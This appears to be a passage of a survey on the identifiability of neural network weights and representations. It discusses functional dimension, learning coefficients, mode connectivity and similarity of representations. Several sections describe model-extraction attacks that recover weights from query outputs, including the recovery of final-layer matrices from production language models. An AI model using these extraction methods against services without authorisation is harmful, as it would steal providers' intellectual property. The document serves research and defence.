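Finding signs in deep layers is also still a problem when only labels are available. For fully connected networks, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) tests its method on each layer given the true weights of all earlier layers, because the existing sign test made mistakes in deep layers.

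Rounding the scores hides the small differences that the 2020 method relies on. However, *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) argues that limited precision does not prevent recovery in general, since labels alone can be enough and are even coarser than rounded scores. The paper mainly targets a defence that trains neurons to have similar weights, which makes it hard to tell which neuron produced a given fold. It overcomes this defence by grouping the observations more carefully.

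### One layer of a production language model

A language model's last step multiplies a hidden state, a vector with h entries, by a matrix W to give a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because h is much smaller than the vocabulary, the score vectors for all possible prompts lie in an h-dimensional subspace. Someone who collects enough score vectors can therefore find h by counting how many are linearly independent, and can compute the subspace from those vectors.

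Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this to OpenAI's models with the company's permission. They recovered the final matrices of two models, ada and babbage, for less than 20 dollars, and found that the models' hidden states have 1,024 and 2,048 entries. The typical errors in the recovered matrices were 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁴. They also found the width of GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to make the method harder to use.

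The errors are this small only after applying the linear change of coordinates that best matches the recovered matrix to W, because the queries determine only W·G for some unknown invertible matrix G. Replacing W by W·G and every hidden state v by G⁻¹·v leaves all scores unchanged. The structure of a transformer narrows G down to a rotation or reflection, but Carlini and colleagues know of no efficient way to use this fact. One can therefore tell from the recovered matrix which combinations of scores the model can produce, but not what any single entry of the hidden state does.

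The method can also show that a model uses fewer hidden dimensions than its architecture provides. GPT-2 Small has 768, but the method found 757, and Carlini and colleagues confirmed that the model effectively uses only 757.

Low-precision storage might remove the remaining ambiguity. Production models often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, and only one of the infinitely many matrices W·G should fit such a coarse grid of values. Finding that matrix is NP-hard in general, so no known method is efficient in every case.

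### Networks wider than they need to be

Methods based on folds don't work for smooth activation functions. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) instead trains new networks, called students, to imitate the target's outputs. Students the same size as the target tend to get stuck at a poor fit. Students four times as wide reliably reach a near-perfect fit, but they contain redundant neurons.

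Suppose the target computes 3·tanh(2x + 1). One perfect student might compute

tanh(2x + 1) + 2·tanh(2x + 1) + 4·tanh(0.7x) − 4·tanh(0.7x),

and another

5·tanh(2x + 1) − 2·tanh(2x + 1) + 6·tanh(5 − 1.3x) − 6·tanh(5 − 1.3x).

Someone who examined only the first student might look for the purpose of the two neurons that respond to 0.7x, which cancel each other exactly. The second student has no such neurons. The two students share only the incoming weight 2 and the bias 1.

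A student network that reproduces the target perfectly must contain every neuron of the target at least once, but its redundant neurons can differ from one training run to the next. Martinelli and colleagues therefore trained several students, grouped neurons with similar incoming weights and kept the groups that recurred across students. They recovered the incoming weights of shallow and deep networks, up to sign or scale, without knowing the layer widths in advance. The recovered layers were less than 10 per cent too wide.

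The method is meant to find the smallest network that computes the function. If the target network contained duplicate neurons, a successful recovery would merge them, so it would return the neurons needed to compute the function, not necessarily those of the original network.

### How many inputs are enough

Fold-based algorithms choose their inputs as they go, but the inputs in a fixed data set may not be enough to determine the weights. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) gives a test for whether they are. As long as no neuron switches on or off at any of the inputs, the outputs depend linearly on the products of weights along paths through the network. The path products that fit the data therefore form a flat space, while those that some choice of weights can produce form a curved surface. The weights are locally identifiable,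 up to rescaling, exactly when the flat space and the surface meet at a single point in the neighbourhood.

In practice, a computer replaces the surface with its tangent space and calculates matrix ranks, which gives one necessary condition and one slightly stronger sufficient condition. For the network 2·ReLU(3x − 1) + 4·ReLU(x + 2), a hundred inputs above 1/3 are not enough, because all their outputs lie on the line 10x + 6 and so fix only two numbers, whereas the functional dimension is five. The five inputs −3, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are enough. The test does not find the weights, but someone who has found weights that fit the data can use it to decide whether to collect more data.

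*Finite Probes Suffice* shows that if the activation function is analytic, as tanh is, and the network has q weights, almost any 2q + 1 inputs are enough to tell apart any two functions the architecture can compute. A tanh network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output has seven weights, counting biases, so its outputs on almost any 15 inputs determine its whole function. If the network is irreducible, Sussmann's theorem then implies that the function determines the weights, up to the order of the hidden neurons and sign flips.

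No finite set of inputs does this for all ReLU networks. Three neurons can compute

ReLU(x − p) − 2·ReLU(x − p − ε) + ReLU(x − p − 2ε),

a triangular bump that is zero outside the interval from p to p + 2ε and so fits between any two test inputs. A weaker guarantee is possible if the weights are bounded. A ReLU network that agrees with the target on enough random inputs is probably close to it on average, and for L layers the number of inputs needed grows like L·q·ln q. This controls the function but not the weights, because nearly equal functions can have very different weights.

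Someone who can also observe the hidden layers needs far fewer inputs. For tanh and similar activation functions, undoing the activation leaves a system of linear equations for each layer. One more input than the width of the widest layer is then enough to recover generic weights exactly, including the order of the neurons.

Even when the data determine the weights, finding them may be infeasible. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite Blum and Rivest's 1993 proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a three-neuron network can fit a given list of inputs and outputs. An observer who can choose the inputs is unlikely to face this difficulty.

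### Attention heads from queries

For attention layers, *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* provides an algorithm that sees only one number per query, calculated from the last token's output. This number is a sum over all heads, so the algorithm first has to separate them. It submits sequences with one altered token and m copies of another. Extra copies dilute the weight on the altered token at a different rate in each head, and head h changes the output by

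c_h·r_h/(m + r_h).

Here r_h depends on the head's scores and c_h on what it copies from the altered token. With two heads, the changes for m = 1, 2, 3 and 4 determine all four constants. Further queries show which constants belong to the same head when the tokens change.

The algorithm needs 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries for H heads and d numbers per token, or about 28 million when H = 12 and d = 768. For each head, it recovers the combined query-key matrix and a vector that combines the value matrix with the output weights. It can't recover the separate matrices, since insertions change them without changing the function.

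Under conditions that keep the heads sufficiently distinct, small errors in the outputs cause at most proportional errors in the recovered weights. Without those conditions, the ratio of weight error to output error has no upper limit. The algorithm also submits arbitrary vectors as tokens, but a language model's users can submit only tokens from its vocabulary.

### From small networks to large models

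The most precise recoveries show that training can produce identifiable weights. When an algorithm finds a trained network's weights to within 10⁻⁸ from its outputs alone, any network that computes the same function very probably has the same neurons, apart from their order and scale. An explanation may then refer to the input at which a neuron switches, because an equivalent network would have a neuron that switches there too. The idle weights in the eight-layer networks do not support such explanations.

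This doesn't extend automatically to large models. In their 2024 paper, Carlini and colleagues give five reasons why the earlier methods fail on production language models:

- The inputs are tokens, so an observer cannot change them by tiny amounts.
- The activation functions are not ReLU.
- The models contain attention, normalisation and residual connections.
- They are orders of magnitude larger than any network recovered so far.
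- Their outputs have limited precision.

They saw no obvious way to go beyond the final layer. Neither these obstacles to recovery nor the successes on small networks show whether the weights of large models are identifiable. Most of the fully recovered networks were narrow, with layers that shrank or kept the same width from input to output, and extra neurons and layers create more opportunities for dead, idle and always-active neurons.

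Liu and colleagues searched a box in which every input ran from −1,000 to 1,000, far beyond the values in real images. A weight that affects the output somewhere in that box may have no effect on any real image. Recovering weights by searching such a wide range therefore doesn't show that a network's behaviour on real data determines the weights used to explain that behaviour.

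## Measured redundancy in random and trained networks

Gegenfurtner and colleagues' sign criterion gives the exact share of identifiable settings for some networks with two hidden layers. Nobody has a comparable formula for deeper networks, and checking all the folds of a network is impractical. Researchers therefore estimate a network's redundancy from its functional dimension at a particular weight setting.

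### Estimating the functional dimension

For each input in a set, a program computes the gradient of the output, which lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The gradients form a matrix with one row per input and one column per weight, and the rank of this matrix is the estimate.

For the network 2·ReLU(3x − 1) + 4·ReLU(x + 2), the gradient at x = 1 is (2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 3, 1). The first three entries are for the first neuron's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight, the next three are for the second neuron's, and the last is for the output bias. A matrix whose rows are the gradients at inputs above 1/3 has rank at most 2. Adding two inputs between −2 and 1/3 raises the rank to 4, and adding one below −2 raises it to the maximum of 5.

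Adding inputs can raise the measured rank but never lower it, so any finite set of inputs gives a lower bound on the full rank. A small set also limits the estimate, because the measured rank can't exceed the number of inputs times the number of outputs. If the estimate reaches the theoretical maximum, which is the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, it must be correct. A lower estimate means either that the network has extra redundancy or that the inputs didn't reveal the full rank.

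Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, bounded the probability that a random sample of inputs is not enough. Each combination of active neurons occurs in some region of the input space. Let p be the probability that a random input lands in the least likely region, and suppose k well-chosen inputs would be enough. Then n random inputs, with n at least 2k/p, are not enough with probability at most 4/(np). In the two-neuron network, k is 5. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the least likely region is x < −2, with p about 0.023, so the risk with 5,000 inputs is at most 3.5 per cent. A deep network may have regions so small that no practical sample reaches them all.

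Two other results help with calculating the rank. According to *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025), the matrix has the same rank as the empirical neural tangent kernel, which contains the inner products between gradients at different inputs. *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024) gives an upper bound on the rank for networks with one output, based on which paths through the network are open at each input. This bound applies only to the chosen inputs, so it doesn't show whether other inputs would raise the rank.

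### Random networks

Grigsby and colleagues (2023) estimated the functional dimension of 5,000 randomly initialised ReLU networks for each of several architectures. The networks had one output, and in the main experiment their input dimension equalled the width of their hidden layers. Depth counts the layers of weights, so a network of depth 4 has three hidden layers. The table shows the percentage of networks that reached the maximum functional dimension.

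| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 48 | 66 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A network of depth 6 and width 15 fails the test if its dimension is even one below the maximum of 1,140, so a single idle connection is enough to fail it. The 95 per cent of these networks that fell short may therefore still have mostly well-determined weights. Reaching the maximum rules out continuous hidden symmetries near the current weights, but a distant setting of the weights could still compute the same function.

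Grigsby and colleagues suggest that in deeper networks, later layers have more opportunities to shut neurons off or erase what earlier layers computed. In wider networks with more inputs, the folds of neighbouring layers are more likely to cross. The number of inputs seems to matter, because the share of networks with full dimension fell slightly when the team kept five inputs and widened only the hidden layers.

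They could not fully explain the pattern of missing dimensions. In several architectures, the estimates clustered at values about one network width apart. A dead neuron should remove twice that many dimensions and an idle connection only one, so neither accounts for the spacing. That leaves the other two mechanisms they had described, in which a later ReLU erases earlier pieces or the activations lie in a flat subset.

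These were small networks with random weights, and Grigsby and colleagues left the effect of training to future work.

### During and after training

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues tracked the functional dimension of a network as it learned to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The network had 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 30 neurons each and ten outputs. It had 25,720 weights, so its maximum functional dimension was 25,630. They trained it for 3,000 passes over 6,000 images and measured the rank separately on the training images, 20,000 other images and 20,000 random inputs.

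On random inputs, the rank began at the maximum and fell to 24,769 during training. Training therefore seems to have added 861 redundant dimensions, about 3 per cent of the number of weights, to the 90 that come from rescaling. The true increase could be smaller, because the random inputs may have missed some regions. In most of the other experiments, the rank on random inputs was still at or very near the maximum after training.

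The rank fell throughout training on the training images. It fell more slowly on the other images. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues conclude that images of digits alone do not determine these networks' weights, even locally, and that an observer would need inputs unlike any digit. This result is a measured example of the problem with recovery algorithms that search far outside the range of real images.

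An explanation tested only on digit images may therefore include claims about weights that those images don't determine. These claims can be true of this network, whose weights are known, but false of another network that would assign the same probabilities to every image.

### Why training leaves weights undetermined

One source of redundancy is a surplus of neurons, as in reducible tanh networks. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with up to 85 neurons per hidden layer, although 12 were enough to classify every training image correctly. As the width grew, the maximum dimension rose almost in proportion to the number of weights, while the rank on images levelled off.

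They also made the task harder by giving some training images random labels, which the network had to memorise. In networks with 50 or 60 neurons per layer, the rank on the training images rose as they randomised more labels. With 30 neurons per layer, the rank rose at first and then stayed roughly level. A network with spare capacity seems to leave more directions unused when the task is simple.

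The data also create redundancy. If a pixel is black in every image, its value is always zero, so the weights attached to it don't affect the output. With 30 neurons in the first hidden layer, each such pixel leaves 30 weights undetermined. When Bona-Pellissier and colleagues added strong random noise to the training images, the rank on those images rose almost to the maximum.

Neurons can also be inactive, or active only where a later neuron ignores them. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) describe a class of networks with seven weights whose functional dimension is only two. One member is

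ReLU(ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) − 1) = ReLU(x − 2).

The second inner neuron is active whenever x is below −1, but it has no effect on the output because the output neuron is off for those inputs. A record of activations would still show it responding reliably to negative inputs. With different signs, the same architecture reaches a functional dimension of five.

Low-rank weights are another source of redundancy. If an attention head's queries are all zero, its keys can take any values without affecting the output. For tokens with 768 entries and keys with 64, this gives 49,152 free numbers instead of the usual 4,096. Activations that span only k of n directions leave n − k free directions in the incoming weights of each neuron in the next layer. Training favours low rank in linear networks, which have no activation function, and Bona-Pellissier and colleagues describe this as the best-understood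 case. The unused final hidden dimensions of GPT-2 Small are a similar case in a language model.

### Nearly the same function

Under a rank measure, a direction in weight space is redundant only if it has no effect on the function, so a direction with a tiny effect counts as much as one with a large effect. In practice, rounding forces the analyst to choose a threshold below which effects count as zero. In Konda's attention network, a standard threshold excluded twelve genuine dimensions.

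Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures redundancy by volume instead. It asks how much of the weight space has a loss within ε of the minimum, and how quickly this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, give the general law for smooth (analytic) losses:

volume ≈ c·ε^λ·(ln(1/ε))^(m−1).

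The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. The local learning coefficient is the same exponent computed over a small neighbourhood of the trained weights. If the data determine all d weights in the ordinary way, λ equals d/2, and redundancy lowers λ.

Consider a network that computes a·b·x and should output zero. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, its loss is (ab)². The loss is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the solutions form two lines that cross at the origin. In the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the loss is below ε when |ab| < √ε, which is a region with area

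4√ε·(1 + ½·ln(1/ε)).

Hence λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The table compares this with a loss that determines both weights and one that determines only a.

| Loss | λ | m | Area for ε = 0.01 | Area for ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 1 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.0000031 |
| a² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.0040 |
| (ab)² | 1/2 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.032 |

Near (1, 0) the loss is approximately b², so only the b direction matters. At the crossing point, (0, 0), the gradients with respect to a and b are both zero, so the rank is zero. Moving both weights away from zero still changes the function, although a rank of zero would suggest that neither weight matters. The learning coefficient is 1/2 at both points, and the extra volume near the crossing appears in the logarithm.

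Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) prove in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that λ is half the rank if the rank stays constant near the trained weights. In simple cases, a direction adds 1/2 to λ if the loss rises quadratically along it, 1/4 if the loss rises only as the fourth power, and nothing if the direction is unused.

Strictly, λ describes the limit of ever smaller losses, where even a very slight curvature eventually counts in full. Near-redundancy depends on the scale at which we look. For a quadratic loss, Ji and colleagues' estimate adds up

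½·sμ/(1 + sμ)

over all directions, where μ is the curvature in one direction and s grows as the analyst distinguishes smaller changes in loss. Suppose two directions have curvatures of 1 and 0.0001. With s = 100 the estimate is 0.50, as if only one direction mattered. With s = 1,000,000 it is almost 1, as if both did. The weights and the function are the same in both calculations.

### Estimates for language models

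Researchers usually estimate the local learning coefficient by sampling. A program makes random changes to the trained weights, favours those that keep the loss low, and averages the increase in loss. Urdshals and colleagues applied this method to models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. They compared the estimates with how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with larger coefficients were generally harder to compress. When they compressed by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

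This supports using the estimates to measure how precisely the weights must be set, but nobody knows the true coefficient of a large transformer. Equal loss is also a weaker condition than equal behaviour, since two models can make different mistakes and have the same average loss.

Ji and colleagues avoided this second problem by measuring how much a changed model's predictions differ from the original's. They studied Pythia-1B, which has 128 attention heads and 16 MLP blocks, on the task of closing nested brackets. The standard sampler moved weights by several times their size and changed the model's predictions, so it explored other functions as well as near-copies of the trained one. When they allowed only weight changes that preserved the predictions, the estimate depended almost entirely on curvature.

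They measured this curvature for all 144 components at 154 points in training and found no clear gap between the directions that matter and those that don't. The number of directions that matter kept growing as they included smaller effects. The number of redundant weights in this model therefore depends on the tolerance chosen.

Ji and colleagues also tested whether the most tightly constrained components were the ones that mattered most when ablated. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 on artificial bracket strings in the final model, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Across training, changes in curvature tracked changes in the effect of ablation, but much of this relationship came from a trend shared by the whole model. The geometry around the weights may help researchers find important components, but it doesn't replace intervening on them.

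Researchers also use the coefficient to detect when a model acquires new internal structure. Its estimates change at known stages of training, but according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, researchers had mostly matched these changes to events afterwards and had not yet predicted a transition in advance.

### Are separately trained networks the same network?

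Two training runs that start from different random weights usually end far apart in weight space, even if the resulting networks behave similarly. They might still be nearly the same network with its neurons in a different order. To test this, researchers align the two networks, then move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measure the loss on the way. For networks A and B, the loss barrier is the largest value, over t between 0 and 1, of

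L(tA + (1 − t)B) − [t·L(A) + (1 − t)·L(B)].

If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

The two-neuron network shows why alignment comes first. Suppose B is a copy of 2·ReLU(3x − 1) + 4·ReLU(x + 2) with the neurons swapped. Halfway between the original and B, both neurons have incoming weight 2, bias 0.5 and outgoing weight 3, so the network computes 6·ReLU(2x + 0.5). At x = 0 it outputs 3, whereas the original and B both output 8. If we undo the swap first, every point on the line is the original network and the barrier is zero.

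In 2022 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that separately trained networks become linearly connected once one accounts for the order of their neurons. Later that year, Ainsworth and colleagues supported the conjecture with a group of alignment algorithms called Git Re-Basin, one of which pairs up the two networks' neurons to make their weights as similar as possible. According to *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026), this early success was limited to networks with layer normalisation that were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Jordan and colleagues soon extended it to networks with other kinds of normalisation or none at all.

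How well alignment removes barriers between networks still depends on their width. Kiss and colleagues trained ResNet-20 image classifiers at several widths and aligned them in pairs. Large barriers remained after alignment at the normal width and at twice that width.

Even a zero barrier doesn't establish that two networks are the same up to symmetry, because redundant neurons can also produce one. When two identical neurons together compute 3·tanh(2x + 1), their outgoing weights can be 5 and −2, or 1 and 2. The weights add up to 3 everywhere on the line between these settings, so the barrier is zero, although no reordering or sign flip turns one setting into the other.

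*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that averaging the weights of two trained networks works steadily better as the networks get wider, until the average of two very wide networks performs as well as the originals without any reordering of neurons. There is no reason to expect neurons in the same position to correspond across separate training runs, so a low loss barrier between two such networks is weak evidence that they share the same neurons.

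Kiss and colleagues found a further sign that aligned networks differ. In networks 16 times the normal width, moving one network's weights a tenth of the way towards its aligned partner raised its accuracy on test images by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving towards an unaligned partner lowered it by 0.07 points, and moving in a random direction made almost no difference. If the aligned networks had been copies, moving one towards the other would have changed nothing. The correspondence found by alignment is therefore real, but the networks still differ in what they have learned.

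### Aligning transformers

Aligning two transformers takes more than reordering neurons, because inserting matrices in the attention heads or rotating the residual stream can also leave a network's function unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* searched over this wider set of changes and learned the alignment instead of only matching similar weights. For small vision transformers trained on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this reduced the loss barrier between networks to zero, which simpler matching methods had not done.

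Tran, Bui and colleagues tested a broader range of models in 2026, including vision transformers, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama. Their method first matches the attention heads of two models and then aligns the matrices inside each pair of heads. Several times, they started from a trained model, replaced some of its layers with random weights and retrained only those layers.

When only the first attention layer was retrained, matching the heads alone left 62 to 91 per cent of the original loss barrier. Also aligning the matrices inside the heads reduced it to 7 to 12 per cent. Much of the apparent difference between the retrained heads therefore came from an arbitrary choice of coordinates. An explanation that refers to single entries of a query or key would depend on that choice, which would probably differ in a second training run.

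The table summarises how the result depended on how much of the model they retrained.

| Retrained part | Linearly connected after alignment? |
|---|---|
| First attention layer | Yes |
| All attention layers | Yes |
| First attention layer and the neurons after it | Yes, except on ImageNet |
| All attention layers and all neurons | Only on small datasets |

In the last case, Tran, Bui and colleagues found no connection on ImageNet, a large image dataset, or on the large text datasets WikiText-103, Enwik8 and One Billion Word. They still found none after trying other head orders and other random starting points.

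The successes with partly retrained models are weaker evidence than they may seem. Every run keeps the same other layers frozen, and the new layer must work with them, which limits how different the solutions can be. The same caution applies to *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025), which studied transformers in which a layer contains several alternative blocks of neurons, called experts. It found low-loss paths after matching first the experts and then the neurons inside them, but its main experiments replaced only the first layer's neurons with experts.

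Failures to align two models are also inconclusive. Tran, Bui and colleagues point out that an alignment method can search only the symmetries it includes, and nobody has a complete list for a deep transformer. Even with one, they know of no general way to certify that an alignment is the best possible. A remaining barrier may therefore mean that the method missed the right alignment, or that the two models compute their answers differently, as some small networks trained on the same task do.

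## Solvable models: one function, many internal representations

Researchers have derived all the weight settings that solve a given task for networks without activation functions, but not for deep transformers. These solutions show how much a hidden layer can change without affecting the output, and which additional constraints on the network limit that variation.

### Moving a matrix between layers

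The smallest such network multiplies its input x by a weight a, then multiplies the result by a weight b. If the output should be 6x, every pair of weights with ab = 6 is a solution, such as 2 and 3 or −0.1 and −60. The hidden activation at x = 1 equals a, so it can be any number except zero.

With more neurons, matrices W₁ and W₂ take the place of a and b. Any invertible matrix Q can then move between the layers, as it can between the queries and keys of an attention head:

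(W₂·Q⁻¹)(Q·W₁) = W₂·W₁.

Every hidden vector h becomes Q·h. Suppose W₁ and W₂ are both the identity matrix, so the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have hidden vectors at right angles. If Q has the columns (1, 0) and (3, 1), these become the new hidden vectors. The cosine of the angle between them, a common measure of similarity, rises from 0 to 0.95. Although both networks compute the same function, someone who compared their hidden activations would conclude that the first represents the two inputs as unrelated and the second represents them as nearly the same.

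### Four classes of solution

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived formulas for all weights that minimise the training error of a linear network with one hidden layer. The formulas hold for any training data and any learning method, provided that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower. Braun and colleagues divide the solutions into four overlapping classes:

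- **General solutions** reach the lowest possible training error and meet no other requirement.
- **Least-squares solutions** also make the overall map W₂·W₁ as small as possible, so the output ignores input directions that never occur in the data. They all compute the same function and so make up a single fibre.
- **Minimum representation-norm solutions** minimise the sum of the squared hidden activations on the training data and the squared output weights.
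- **Minimum weight-norm solutions** minimise the sum of all squared weights.

A network with two inputs and one hidden neuron shows the difference. It computes b·(a·x₁ + c·x₂), and its only training example is the input (1, 0) with the target 6. The second input is zero in that example, so the data don't constrain c.

| Class | a and b | c |
|---|---|---|
| General | Any pair with ab = 6 | Anything |
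| Least-squares | Any pair with ab = 6 | 0 |
| Minimum representation-norm | Both 2.45 or both −2.45 | Anything |
| Minimum weight-norm | Both 2.45 or both −2.45 | 0 |

The two minimum-norm classes balance the layers because, for a given product ab, the sum a² + b² is smallest when a and b are equal.

In wider networks, the hidden layer of a general or least-squares solution can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the output weights cancel it. Suppose the target is 6x₁ and x₂ also varies in the data. Two hidden neurons could compute x₁ + 5x₂ and x₂, with output weights 6 and −30. The output is then 6x₁, although x₂ dominates the hidden layer.

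Braun and colleagues used this freedom in a task where the network had to place items in a hierarchy of categories. They chose a general solution in which the items' hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant. The outputs were still optimal, but the similarities between hidden vectors no longer reflected the hierarchy.

The representational similarity matrix contains the inner product of the hidden vectors for every pair of inputs. General and least-squares solutions allow many such matrices. Within each of the two minimum-norm classes, the training inputs' hidden vectors can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which doesn't change inner products, so each class has a unique similarity matrix. In the hierarchy task, the matrix for minimum representation-norm solutions reflects the hierarchy, while the one for minimum weight-norm solutions mixes the hierarchy with similarities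 between the input vectors.

Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine its similarity matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix depends on which solution the network has. Even a task-specific representation doesn't give individual neurons a fixed role, because a rotation mixes the neurons without changing the similarity matrix.

### Comparing networks by their activations

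Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often compare two networks by correlating their similarity matrices or by predicting one network's activations from the other's. Braun and colleagues tested both methods while the weights drifted at random within a class of solutions. The correlation between similarity matrices stayed constant when both solutions were task-specific, but it fluctuated unpredictably when either was task-agnostic, even if both networks computed the same function.

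Predicting one network's activations from another's was also a misleading way to compare their functions. Task-agnostic activations predicted those of other networks well even when the functions differed, because they retained more information about the input. A linear decoder trained on the initial hidden activations soon failed as the weights drifted, although the network's output stayed the same.

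Whether similar representations imply similar functions depends partly on the definition of "function". Braun and colleagues compare what networks output, so two networks with identical hidden activations can differ in function if their output weights differ. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, instead ask what an ideal readout could predict from each representation. Under that definition, two representations with the same information about the input are functionally similar for every task that depends only on the input. Under both definitions, similar functions do not imply similar representations, because two networks can solve the same task while retaining different information that the task doesn't require.

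### What robustness selects

Braun and colleagues considered three advantages that might explain why trained networks often have representations that reflect their task, when so many others are possible. These were better performance on new data, tolerance of noisy inputs and tolerance of noisy weights. Only tolerance of noisy weights favours task-specific representations.

The network b·a·x shows why. The table gives the mean squared error at x = 1 when random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 affect either the input or both weights.

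| a | b | Error from input noise | Error from weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 | 2.45 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 0.36 | 36 |

Sensitivity to input noise and performance on new data are properties of the function. They depend only on the product ab, which is 6 in every row, so they are the same for every member of a fibre. Sensitivity to weight noise can differ between members, because an error in a is multiplied by b and an error in b by a.

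For matrices, if the noise in each layer has a suitable scale, the expected loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

‖W₁·X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where the columns of X are the training inputs and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is the quantity that minimum representation-norm solutions minimise. The networks most robust to weight noise are therefore exactly these solutions, and their similarity matrix is unique.

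The theorem describes the best possible robustness but doesn't show that training reaches it. Braun and colleagues point out that penalties on large weights, and gradient descent's tendency to find small ones, would push networks toward it. If two separately trained networks have similar representations, the cause may be this shared pressure rather than the function they both compute.

### Elephants in a ReLU network

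No complete formulas exist for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues used simulations. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits, starting from small weights. They then changed its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted label of every training image the same. This preserves less than the full function, since the numerical outputs could change.

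A stricter test used only changes that preserve the network's outputs on the training data: rescaling neurons, duplicating them, adding neurons with no effect on the output, and changing the first layer's response to input directions that never occur in the data. These changes were enough to make the similarity matrix task-agnostic.

The effects of noise largely matched the linear theory. Across networks trained from eight random starting points, input noise did extra damage only to networks altered along unused input directions, since noise also has components in those directions. Weight noise did more damage to the rescaled and enlarged networks than to the originals, although duplicated neurons averaged out some of the noise. The experiment shows that a trained nonlinear network can also have different internal representations for the same function, but it doesn't show how often training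 produces task-agnostic ones, because the altered networks were built on purpose.

### When outputs determine the final layer

For one layer of a classifier or language model, the outputs can restrict the representation much more. These models usually compute the probability of a label or token y, given an input x, as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. Here f(x) is the final-layer representation, a vector with M entries, and g(y) is the readout vector for y.

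Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models assign the same probabilities to every label for every input, then

f′(x) = A·f(x)

for a single invertible matrix A. The proof compares two labels. The sum in the denominator cancels, so the logarithm of their probability ratio is

(g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x).

This is one linear equation for the M entries of f(x). If the readout vectors are known, M independent equations of this form determine f(x) from the probabilities. The two models may have different readout vectors, and the matrix A accounts for the difference.

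The theorem needs a diversity condition, which is that the differences between readout vectors span all M dimensions. This takes at least M + 1 labels. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) also require the differences between the representations of different inputs to span all M dimensions, but only one of the two models has to meet the condition. They consider it easy to satisfy in GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. However, having enough tokens doesn't guarantee it, as the unused final dimensions of GPT-2 Small show.

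This theorem allows the two models to have different architectures, including different numbers of layers before the last one, so outputs can determine a final representation up to a linear map even if the weights are far from identifiable.

The diversity condition also explains the elephant example. Part of the freedom in a linear network comes from the matrix Q, which the theorem allows. The rest comes from information that the output weights cancel, such as x₂ in the network that computes 6x₁. That network's hidden layer uses two dimensions, but its single output depends on only one combination of them, so the network fails the equivalent condition for linear outputs.

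*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) works out what equal outputs still determine without the diversity condition. Suppose a representation has two entries, u and v, and every token's readout vector has the same second entry. Then v adds the same amount to every token's score and cancels in the probabilities, so another model could replace v with v³ or with a random code for each input. In general, equal outputs determine only the part of the representation that affects the probabilities, again up to an invertible linear map. This part has the same dimension in all models with the same outputs, even if their representations have different widths.

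If the final layer has biases, every representation can also be shifted by the same vector, because a change in the biases can cancel the shift. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved that when two such models have equal output scores, an affine map (a linear map followed by a shift) relates their final representations. The spanning conditions now apply to the representations with a constant 1 appended and to the readout vectors with their biases appended.

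### Nearly equal outputs

Two separately trained models almost never have identical outputs. Researchers usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that this divergence can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates the two models' representations.

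Unlikely labels make this possible. Suppose two models both recognise a cat with near certainty, but one gives "spaceship" a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the other 10⁻¹². The difference hardly affects the KL divergence, but the representation depends on the logarithms of such probabilities, which here are −13.8 and −27.6.

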